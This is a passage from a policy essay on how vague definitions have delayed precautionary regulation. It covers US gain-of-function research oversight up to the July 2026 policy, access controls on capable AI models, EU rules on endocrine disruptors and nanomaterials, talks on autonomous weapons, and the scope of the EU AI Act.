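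The pause lasted just over three years. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. Funding agencies had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen counted as a potential pandemic pathogen if it was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent, to spread uncontrollably, and to cause significant illness or death. The framework did not count naturally occurring pathogens as "enhanced", however dangerous they were.

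The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this wording five years later in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). It pointed out that HHS had given agencies no standard for deciding what is "reasonably anticipated", so they could interpret the phrase inconsistently, and HHS could not be sure that it was reviewing every proposal it should. How likely an experiment is to produce such a pathogen is an empirical uncertainty that experts can at least estimate, but the phrase is vague about how high that likelihood must be, and officials have to decide.

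### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024, the White House published a policy that merged the oversight of enhanced pathogens with that of other dual-use research of concern. It explained that a "reasonably anticipated" outcome is one that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial" likelihood, which excludes outcomes they think possible but highly unlikely. "Non-trivial" also has borderline cases, but reviewers who follow this explanation are less likely to disagree than reviewers who have only the phrase "reasonably anticipated."

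Nobody found out how well the 2024 policy worked. Institutions had a year to prepare for it before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), and it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

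The order's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, resembles the 2014 wording in referring to enhancing pathogenicity or increasing transmissibility. But it is broader, in large part because it covers any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and covered only those. It also adds a list of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to treatment.

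Two days after the order, the NIH told grant holders to look for potentially dangerous research among their own projects, although it had not yet received guidance on how to apply the order (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). By late July, it had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for research on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for such research. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the clause on resistance to treatment. The group said that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the tuberculosis bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. An internal letter listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

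Treatment Action Group has an interest in the matter, but the NIH's own account supports part of the complaint. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement that the agency had asked staff to identify projects that could fall under the definition. According to the statement, staff made the list, then "inappropriately" judged which projects were dangerous and shortened it. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Washington Post reported that he had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that agency reviewers considered safe.

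The staff and Memoli disagreed about how to treat cases that might or might not belong to the category. His approach is defensible if a pause is short, because a few weeks' delay does most projects little harm and gives reviewers time to look at them. But the government had not yet set up the process that would decide which projects could restart, and officials missed the 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy by more than ten months. Opponents of gain-of-function research were also unhappy. Reason (2025) reported indications that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

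### The policy of July 2026

The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, withdraws federal money from research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible and recreating one that has been eradicated. Research that could "potentially" lead to these outcomes goes into a separate category. Agencies may fund it once an independent body has confirmed that it isn't the prohibited kind, a check that should normally take no more than 90 days. Like Birch's investigation priorities, the extra category gives officials an option besides allowing or forbidding an unclear case.

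ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the preparedness agency within HHS, claims that the policy turns "complex and subjective policies" into "a single, clear standard". This seems too generous, because the policy does not define "substantial risk", although it defines "has the potential" in the same terms as the 2024 explanation of "reasonably anticipated". A scientist can infer that a more than trivial chance of a bad outcome calls for a review, but cannot tell how large the chance must be before the work is prohibited. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published six weeks later, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for "dangerous gain-of-function".

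The word "achieves" causes a different problem, because scientists do not know their results in advance. Anyone who finds that an experiment may have become dangerous has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This penalty gives scientists a strong reason to avoid unclear cases. They can get an answer from the review body before starting, which partly offsets this, provided they realise they should ask.

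A footnote in the policy also mixes the questions of what is dangerous and what is worthwhile. Under it, officials are to weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible damage. If they do this when deciding whether an experiment meets the definition, they could put two equally risky experiments in different categories because only one might lead to a vaccine. Officials do have to weigh benefits against risks, but it would be clearer to call both experiments dangerous and allow one anyway.

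Scientists disagreed about the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" that the country needs to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a longtime critic of risky virology, welcomed the separate treatment of "grey zones" because no list can cover everything that biologists might do.

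The policy did not end the suspensions straight away. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects identified in 2025 would remain on hold until the agency issued its own requirements. The policy set a deadline of 18 October for creating the review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions, which then had until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. Even if everyone met these deadlines, some researchers would have waited well over a year to learn whether their work belonged to the category.

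### Control by list and control by function

Regulators can control either named agents or any work that could produce a certain result. The Federal Select Agent Program uses a list of named agents, and anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin must register. In 2023 the programme covered 226 institutions and 8,599 people. A laboratory manager can check whether a pathogen is on the list without judging how dangerous it is.

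The list has trouble with new diseases. When SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, appeared, officials told GAO that listing it would have imposed reports and inspections on places that were diagnosing and treating patients. The law let them waive these requirements for at most 60 days. But with the virus off the list, risky experiments with it could escape the programme's oversight. Listing a virus covers both a swab from a sick patient and an attempt to make the virus deadlier, so the list was bound to cover too little or too much.

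A rule based on function can distinguish these cases and can also cover an agent that nobody has seen before. Its weakness is that someone must predict what an experiment will produce. The tuberculosis suspensions show how this can go wrong, since a study of how bacteria become resistant may look much like an attempt to make them resistant. More research also has to be checked. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) points out that institutions must now compare all their life sciences research with the definitions, including work that nobody suspects of being risky.

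For almost 50 years, the NIH has also used a technique to decide which research needs oversight. Its main biosafety guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. This made sense when genetic engineering was new, but much of that work is harmless, and some dangerous work doesn't involve such material. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the guidelines to all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

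Regulators can combine a list with a description of function. Under a 2012 US policy, research could count as dual-use research of concern only if it involved one of 15 named agents and aimed at one of seven kinds of result. Requiring both conditions catches fewer harmless projects but misses risky work on unlisted agents. Accepting either condition would catch more of that work, but also more harmless projects. As in the earlier example of a law covering a whole band of AI models, the better choice depends on how burdensome the precaution is. It may make sense to require a short form for any project that meets either condition, but to withdraw funding only from projects that meet both.

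Some omissions have nothing to do with how officials define the category. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that the private sector carries out a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The 2026 policy mainly controls federal money and can only encourage institutions without it to follow similar procedures. Congress would have to pass a law to close this gap.

### AI models and biology

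AI could make some gain-of-function experiments unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service mentions biological design tools and modelling among the proposed safer alternatives. These tools are also dual-use, because they could help someone design a harmful agent.

The United States Government's policy applies when scientists plan to create or modify in the laboratory an agent that they designed by computer and that meets one of the definitions. Purely computational research is exempt, even if it produces a new design, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government would set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but did not call for a ban.

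This line is fairly easy to apply, and it makes sense as a precaution against accidents, because a design on a computer cannot infect anybody. It works less well against deliberate misuse, because someone who obtained the design could try to make the agent without federal funding.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation, and recommends regulating their uses and the effects of those uses instead. People use the same model to screen job applicants, write children's stories and check computer code, and each use carries different risks. A rule for the model as a whole has to rely on features that all these uses share, such as the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it. In 2023, for example, the US government set a lower computing threshold for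 models trained mainly on biological data. Size and computing are easy to measure but are often poor guides to the harm a particular use might do.

Rules about how a technology is used suit a company that screens job applicants, because an inspector can visit the company and fine it. Someone planning an attack won't comply with such rules, and the attack is already illegal. Preventing it depends on whether he can get the ability to carry it out.

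### Controlling access

Governments regulate morphine by controlling who can get it. A pharmacist gives it to a patient with a prescription and refuses it to someone without one. The Select Agent Program works partly this way, since it checks people as well as listing pathogens.

In 2026, some AI developers began treating their most capable models similarly. They released a public version that refuses certain advanced requests and gave vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. This approach suits cyber defence because a hospital's security team, which wants to repair weaknesses in the hospital's network, looks for the same ones an intruder would use to break in. Their requests to the model may be identical, so the developer needs to know who is asking and what system they are allowed to test.

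The developer then does not need a sharp definition of a dangerous model. Suppose 1,000 people want the unrestricted version of a model. Of these, 990 are defenders who would each do 10 units of good with it, and ten are attackers who would each do 2,000 units of harm. Giving the model to everyone would produce 9,900 units of good and 20,000 of harm. If the developer instead vets applicants and admits 80% of the defenders but only one attacker, the model does 7,920 units of good and 2,000 of harm. If four or more attackers got through, the developer would do better to withhold the model.

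The result depends heavily on how much harm each attacker could do. If a single attacker could do 1,000,000 units of harm, the chance of admitting even one would have to be below about 0.8%. Some misuse of biology may be this harmful, and vetting would rarely be reliable enough. A developer may do better to leave the ability out of the model for everyone. Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, is an example. Its developers kept its training data free of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses for good reasons.

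Controlled access also works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can use the model without permission. A developer that releases a restricted version can widen access later, but it cannot take back published weights.

### Fairness, secrecy and the choice of vetters

In the invented example, vetting turns away 198 honest defenders, a fifth of the applicants, and these may disproportionately be people without an institution to vouch for them. A bank can easily show that it has a security department, while a volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies may have only her code to show. If she is refused, attackers with their own tools may find the flaws in her software before she does. The 2026 biology policy similarly relies on a person's affiliation. It bars federal funding for all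 research in countries of concern, which is simple to enforce but excludes harmless projects along with risky ones.

Vetting moves some of the vagueness from tools to people. A student who probes a company's network without permission, planning to warn the company about any flaws, is a borderline case of a "legitimate" security researcher. The vetter may know everything about her plans and still be unsure how to classify her. However, access can come in degrees, so she could use the model on a practice network first and apply for more access later.

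The people who vet research may also be hard to hold to account. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* quotes the auditors' complaint that "little is known about the composition" of the group that reviewed pathogen research under the 2017 framework. Outsiders could not tell whether it had the right expertise. A later audit found that HHS still did not routinely publish key details about risks and safeguards, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of why a project is risky could help someone misuse it, but that does not justify hiding who the reviewers are or how many applications they refuse. The 2026 policy requires the new review body to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations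 every year.

An AI developer that vets its own customers has a conflict of interest. It earns money from those it admits, and it may be tempted to refuse a competitor or a critic. GAO judges oversight partly by whether the overseer has technical expertise, can enforce its decisions, and is separate from those it oversees. A developer probably has the expertise and can cut off a customer at once, but it is not independent.

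A government would not necessarily do the job neutrally. When Memoli overruled the NIH's reviewers, scientists who had passed one review lost their funding in another. Developers and governments could both reduce the damage from such decisions by telling the people they refuse why, as far as security allows, and letting someone not involved in the original decision hear an appeal.

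## Chemicals, nanomaterials and weapons that were hard to define

Officials have also struggled to define hazards outside gain-of-function research. The European Union (EU) took years to decide what counts as a hormone-disrupting chemical or a nanomaterial, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without adopting a treaty or a formal definition.

### Endocrine disruptors

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones, which carry signals between distant parts of the body. Some are synthetic and others occur naturally. One, bisphenol F, forms during mustard production, according to the European Commission's *Defining criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors* (2016). In 2002 a World Health Organization (WHO) programme defined an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that alters how the hormone system works and consequently harms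 health.

EU legislators restricted endocrine disruptors before settling how to identify them. A 2009 law on pesticides and a 2012 law on biocides (products such as disinfectants) bar officials from approving an active ingredient that is an endocrine disruptor, with limited exceptions such as negligible exposure. The laws gave the European Commission until December 2013 to produce scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals.

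The European Commission's communication *on endocrine disruptors and the draft Commission acts setting out scientific criteria* (2016) describes the main disagreements, only some of which involved vagueness. The term "adverse effect" has borderline cases. The European Food Safety Authority thought that brief, minor fluctuations in a cell's chemistry are generally harmless, while lasting changes that impair an organ may be adverse, and it left experts to judge individual cases. The disagreement over whether endocrine disruptors have a safe dose was factual. Toxicologists normally assume that a small enough dose of a chemical does no harm, but some doubted that anyone could establish such a dose for chemicals that may affect a developing fetus at very low levels.

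People also disagreed about potency, meaning how large a dose a chemical needs to have an effect. The Commission compared it with sweetness: sugar and artificial sweeteners are both sweet, but most artificial sweeteners work in much smaller amounts. Two toxicologists who know exactly how potent a weak disruptor is could still disagree about whether to list it, because the answer depends on what they want the list for.

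The laws already set the consequences, so each of these choices would help decide which products could stay on sale. According to the European Commission, its environment department proposed draft criteria in February 2013, but other departments, member states and interested groups could not agree on them. That summer, a group of toxicology journal editors attacked the proposed approach as unscientific. The Commission decided to study the economic and other effects of different criteria first, and it missed the deadline.

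Companies selling pesticides that the final criteria might cover gained from the delay. The campaign group Health Care Without Harm Europe blames industry lobbying for the extra study in *European Commission 'Breached Law' on EDCs Criteria Definition Delay*. The Commission argued that the work was complex and that it was a global pioneer, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs Sweden wins court case against European Commission*. That defence was partly fair, since no other government had adopted legally binding criteria.

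Sweden sued the Commission in July 2014, with support from the European Parliament, the Council and four other member states, and won in December 2015. The Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to meet the deadline, according to the General Court of the European Union's press release, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015). The court held that scientific criticism of the draft was irrelevant. It also found that the law did not require a study of economic effects, and that such a study would not have excused the delay even if it had been required. The Commission had also argued that the deadline was only a target, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016). The judges rejected this and added that the Commission could not reopen the balance legislators had already set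 between trade and health.

The court had to decide only whether officials could keep postponing a definition of endocrine disruptors, not what that definition should be. In *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, Roger (2017) wrote that the main lesson was that strong private opposition does not entitle the Commission to tamper with the level of protection legislators have chosen. She thought the criteria the Commission eventually proposed showed that it had not learned this.

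### The interim criteria

The legislators had prepared for a gap by writing temporary criteria into both laws. The anti-pesticide group PAN Europe (2016) reproduces the pesticide law's wording. Until the final criteria arrived, officials had to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if EU rules classed it as suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction. They could also do so if it was suspected of harming reproduction and was toxic to hormone-producing organs. The biocides law contained nearly the same provisions.

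Officials could apply the first test by looking up two existing classifications. The test relied on a proxy, an easily checked property that the law uses in place of the one that matters. A chemical can cause cancer and damage fertility without acting through hormones, so the test could wrongly include substances that were not endocrine disruptors. It could also miss a disruptor that does not cause cancer, unless officials used their discretion under the second test. The European Commission concluded that the interim criteria could not correctly identify endocrine disruptors by the latest science, and its screening found both kinds of error.

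Even so, a crude interim rule can be much better than none. Suppose 50 pesticides are endocrine disruptors, each of which does 10 units of harm for every year it stays on sale, and banning a harmless pesticide does 4 units of harm a year. With no rule, the total harm is 500 units a year. An interim rule that catches 30 of the disruptors and 20 harmless pesticides reduces this to 280, and final criteria that catch 45 disruptors and five harmless pesticides would reduce it to 70. The interim rule therefore provides about half the benefit of the final criteria, and each year of delay in adopting those criteria adds 210 units of harm. The interim rule would be worse than no rule only if banning a harmless pesticide did more than 15 units of harm a year.

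An interim rule also affects which companies want the dispute over criteria to continue. A company whose disruptor escapes the interim test has a reason to prolong it, while one whose harmless product fails wants better criteria quickly. Legislators who expect manufacturers to obstruct the final rule could therefore make the interim rule fairly strict, though this would cause some unnecessary bans in the meantime.

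### How the EU settled its criteria

In April 2016, 23 scientists, including people who had publicly opposed each other in 2013, met in Berlin for two days. *Scientific principles for the identification of endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (Solecki, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 2016) reports that they did not settle whether these chemicals have a safe dose and did not expect to soon. They agreed that officials could still write criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, because potency and safe doses matter only when estimating how much harm a chemical does at a given dose. They added that the remaining uncertainty should not delay regulation.

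The Commission's June 2016 draft also left potency and safe doses out of the definition. Negotiations continued, and ClientEarth's *Disrupted criteria* (2017) counted four versions by February 2017, none of them adopted. The Commission set the criteria for biocides later that year and those for pesticides in April 2018. *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation* notes that the two sets are identical. The pesticide criteria took effect on 10 November 2018, according to the Commission's corrected text.

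*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018) defines an endocrine disruptor as a substance that has an adverse effect because it alters the hormone system. Assessors need to show only a biologically plausible link between the two, because conclusive proof would rarely be available. The definition closely follows the WHO's from 2002, so the years of dispute added rules about evidence but no new concept. The final criteria still include vague words such as "impairment".

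Even after the definition was settled, many suspected endocrine disruptors lacked a formal classification, according to a later review, *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives on Chemical Risk Assessment of Pesticides*, which describes implementation as uneven. In 2023 the European Union added endocrine disruptors to its general system for classifying chemicals, with a separate category for suspected ones. The Commission had rejected such a category for pesticides in 2016. The category was easier to accept in the general system because the immediate effect of classification there is usually a warning label, not a ban.

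### Nanomaterials

A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Some materials behave differently as particles a few dozen nanometres wide, partly because a gram of tiny particles has a much larger surface area than a gram of coarse ones. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended that EU law define a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The definition covers natural, accidentally produced and manufactured particles.

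This definition is precise, but its numbers were partly set by convention. The Commission's scientific advisers had found no scientific evidence that 100 nanometres was the right upper limit. They had suggested counting a material if as few as 0.15% of its particles were that small, and a 2010 draft had set the threshold at 1%. Manufacturers preferred to measure the share of small particles by weight, which would have covered far fewer products.

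Suppose a powder contains round particles of two sizes, 50 and 500 nanometres across. Each large particle weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one. If the small particles make up 1% of the powder's weight, they account for about 91% of its particles. The powder reaches the 50% limit by number when the small particles make up 0.1% of its weight. A definition based on particle counts therefore covers many pigments and fillers that companies had sold for decades without thinking of them as nanotechnology.

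Three months before the Commission adopted the definition, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard argued against having one in a *Nature* comment, *Don't define nanomaterials* (2011). He had once supported a regulatory definition, but now thought that no single size range captured what matters for risk, because the size at which particles begin to behave unusually varies between materials. He wanted regulators to work from a list of properties, such as particle size and surface area, and to set values that would trigger action, which they could revise as evidence accumulated.

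Hermann Stamm, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, replied in *Nanomaterials should be defined* (2011) that EU laws were beginning to include special requirements for nanomaterials, so companies and inspectors had to know which materials the requirements covered. The definition would only identify materials for closer attention, and he did not think that calling something a nanomaterial meant it was dangerous.

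Maynard was right that size is a poor measure of danger, but his proposal would still have needed definitions, because each trigger value is itself a small definition. Stamm's reply is convincing when meeting the definition leads only to a label or a request for safety data, since complying then costs the maker of a harmless material little. The reply would be much weaker if meeting the definition led to an automatic ban, as it mostly does for endocrine disruptors in pesticides under EU law.

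The Commission's recommendation did not bind anyone until legislators used it in a law, as they did for biocides in 2012. Cosmetics already had a separate definition, which covered only insoluble or persistent materials that were made deliberately. An ingredient could therefore be a nanomaterial in a disinfectant but not in a face cream. From 2013, cosmetics manufacturers had to print "nano" beside any nanomaterial on the label. The EU's general chemicals law covered nanomaterials throughout, but it did not explicitly require information specific to them until 2020. Companies that could sell nanomaterials without supplying this information probably gained the most from the delay, although scientists also needed time to develop reliable ways of counting particles.

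The Commission planned to review the definition by the end of 2014 but did not publish its revision until June 2022. It kept the size range and the 50% limit, although nobody had discovered a natural boundary at 100 nanometres. It restricted the definition to solid particles and removed an option that had allowed lower limits in specific cases. It also excluded any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, roughly the figure for solid spheres 1,000 nanometres across, so that companies could avoid counting particles in coarse powders. The Commission thus kept a workable cutoff and left its legal consequences to be set in each law.

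### Autonomous weapons

In 2014, governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone having to approve the strike. The person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit or when.

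This description has borderline cases too. It is unclear whether a naval mine that responds to the sound of a warship "selects" its target, or whether a person approves a strike if she has three seconds to cancel it and cannot see what the weapon is aiming at.

Some governments wanted to agree on a definition first. In 2018 China proposed defining autonomous weapons by several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn to do things beyond human expectations. British military doctrine from 2017 described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding a commander's higher-level intent. Hardly any existing weapon met either description, so a treaty that used them would not have covered the weapons armies were buying.

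Defining a weapon before banning its production still makes sense, because inspectors have to recognise it before anyone uses it, and two countries cannot check each other's compliance if they mean different things by the same term. But a state that dislikes the ban can keep disputing the definition, and under the convention's consensus rule a single objection prevents agreement.

Other governments and campaigners thought states could agree on how much control people must keep over the use of force without first defining an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for instance, has proposed limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack, the area it may cover and how long it may operate. A naval commander can confine a weapon to one stretch of sea for an hour without deciding whether to call it autonomous. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding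 principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, although they had not agreed on a definition. The principles are not binding, but existing humanitarian law is, and it requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapons they use.

The two approaches suit different precautions. Limits on use can start from a rough description, because a commander can apply them to whatever weapon she has, but a ban on manufacture needs a clearer description. "Meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners often use, also has borderline cases, so starting with control replaces some of the vagueness about the weapon with vagueness about how a person supervises it.

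Negotiators later combined the two approaches in a draft called the "rolling text", which the chair revised as the talks went on. It contained a working "characterisation" of the weapons and proposed rules on human judgement and control. By 2025 it described the weapons, roughly, as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Before the Review Conference of November 2026, the expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

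The conference ended early on 21 November after all-night negotiations. About 100 of the convention's 128 members supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to begin treaty negotiations failed. The members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

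Countries developing these weapons benefit from the delay because they still face no dedicated restrictions. The dispute over definitions may also return. The conference's Swiss chair said the new mandate would help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). But the immediate obstacle in November was the legal force of the rules, which no definition could have resolved.

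The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the US Senate in June, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. The US Department of Defense used almost the same words in a 2012 directive, two years before the international talks began.

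The bill would stop the department from developing, buying or using such weapons, with some exceptions. One allows supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people, within a set area and for a set period. The bill defines the category broadly but exempts the uses its drafters find acceptable, so they do not have to argue that a missile-defence system is not really autonomous.

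The bill is still vague in places. It allows semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator who picks out six tanks has clearly selected a specific group. One who sends a missile to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley probably has not, and one who selects "the tanks that left the village this morning" is somewhere in between. Even the exempted weapons must permit "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a standard rather than a bright-line rule. Congress can tolerate these uncertainties more easily than the convention's members can, because it would be restricting one department of its own government and can order that department to explain how it applies the words.

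### Inferences from the three cases

These three cases are well known partly because their definitions caused trouble, so they cannot show how often vagueness delays precaution. They do suggest that precaution can be delayed even when a usable definition exists. The WHO defined endocrine disruptors 16 years before the EU's pesticide criteria took effect, and the Pentagon had a working definition of autonomous weapons before the international talks started.

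The disputes seem to have been harder to settle where more depended on the result. The criteria for endocrine disruptors would lead to bans, and officials missed the deadline for setting them by years. The nanomaterial definition mostly led to labels and requests for data, and the Commission adopted it despite complaints from all sides. Experts on autonomous weapons made progress on the content of an agreement while its legal force was still undecided. One explanation is that people often dispute a definition when they really object to the restriction. But hormones are harder to study than particle sizes, which might explain part of the difference between the first two cases.

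If the explanation is right, officials could make agreement easier by deciding what belongs to a category separately from what to do with it. But a category without consequences does not protect anyone. The EU's interim criteria avoided this problem by imposing a restriction while the argument continued. They also seem to have been a better safeguard than the legally binding deadline, which the Commission missed.

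AI differs from these cases in two ways that limit the comparison. A pesticide molecule doesn't change while regulators debate it, so criteria written in 2018 could rely on a definition from 2002. AI developers can release several generations of models in the time the Commission took to revise its definition of nanomaterials, so an interim rule for AI would become outdated much faster and need frequent review. There is also no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is, whereas regulators of nanomaterials had an obvious unit of measurement, even if they had to choose the limit by convention.

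AI may be easier to regulate, however, because fewer products and firms are involved. The European Commission screened 347 pesticide ingredients and 98 biocide ingredients when it compared possible criteria, and many companies sell products that contain them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A regulator could name the models covered by an interim rule, then work out a general definition while the rule was in force. This would become harder as more companies learned to build comparable models.

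## How AI laws replace vague terms with measurable ones

Lawmakers have tried two ways of deciding which AI systems their rules cover. Some describe the technology in words, while others apply their rules above a numerical threshold, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses both methods.

### The European definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act's bans and its rules for high-risk systems apply only to systems that meet this definition.

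The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February and formally adopted in July, make two of these conditions very easy to meet. Adaptiveness is optional, since the definition says only that a system "may" have it. A system also has enough autonomy unless people control everything it does by hand. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU*, complained that the wording piles "vagueness on top of vagueness", and noted that most computer programs run automatically once written. The word "may" isn't really vague, though, because an optional condition clearly excludes nothing. The difficulty is that the definition must then rely mostly on "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software.

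Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, given their income and debts. The program learns from the records of 50,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or not. Spam filters and fraud detectors also learn from labelled examples, and the Commission counts both as AI. But the Commission also placed logistic regression among the well-established methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing" and so fall outside the definition. The bank can be unsure which passage applies even if it knows everything about its program.

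The answer matters to the bank because assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Legislators postponed the duties for such uses until December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Linklaters thought the unclear boundary might make little practical difference, because the programs in heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That is probably right about facial recognition, but lenders have used simple statistics for decades, so some of their programs may not clearly be AI.

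The Commission could remove some of the doubt by adding a sentence to its passage on logistic regression, which is mainly about software that speeds up other calculations, to state whether programs that score people are also excluded. Other doubts would remain. The Commission excludes a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, and contrasts it with more complex forecasting systems. These are the ends of a sorites series, because a programmer could turn the first into the second in small steps, such as giving recent days more weight, adding wind and cloud, and replacing the formula with a small neural network that is then enlarged. The Commission accepted that nobody could write an exhaustive list and warned against applying the definition "mechanically".

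An earlier draft of the Act was clearer about the bank's program because it listed the techniques that counted as AI, including statistical approaches. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, criticised that draft for covering all mathematical optimisation, much of which has nothing to do with AI. They compared American, British, European and Brazilian proposals with examples from inside and outside the field, and found none of the definitions appropriate for regulation. EU legislators eventually dropped the list, which left more ordinary software outside the law but made it harder to tell what the law covers.

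### Schuett's proposal to define the risk

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised to cover the EU's draft law), Schuett argued that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define the scope of a law. He proposed that a legal definition should meet six requirements: it should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Flexibility was the only requirement that existing definitions of AI clearly met. They were over-inclusive because they covered harmless game-playing programs, for example. A definition based on achieving goals would also be under-inclusive, since it would leave out a self-driving car that fails at its goal because it cannot recognise pedestrians.

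Schuett recommended that lawmakers instead name the sources of the risk: how developers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. They could combine these, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples).

To the objection that courts handle imprecise words all the time, Schuett replied that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is near the extreme, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. Another objection was that the EU's draft did use a single definition of AI. Schuett called that definition an "empty shell" because the draft's lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what it covered. This reply is weaker now because the Act no longer has the list of techniques, though it still lists high-risk uses.

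He considers none of the three sources of risk enough by itself to define a rule's scope. A vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects, but they are not equally dangerous. Combining the sources excludes more harmless systems but also creates loopholes. A police force could avoid the sample rule by buying a facial recognition system trained by another method.

Schuett's approach is also hard to apply to the most advanced systems. He doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a law, so he suggested regulating abilities that might lead to it, such as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". A spam filter that retrains nightly on messages users report arguably has this ability. To exclude it, a drafter would have to specify how much improvement counts, but a phrase such as "substantial improvement" also has borderline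 cases.

### Counting training compute

A number such as training compute avoids this problem. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. During training, the model repeatedly makes predictions, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. Each adjustment takes a great many of these operations.

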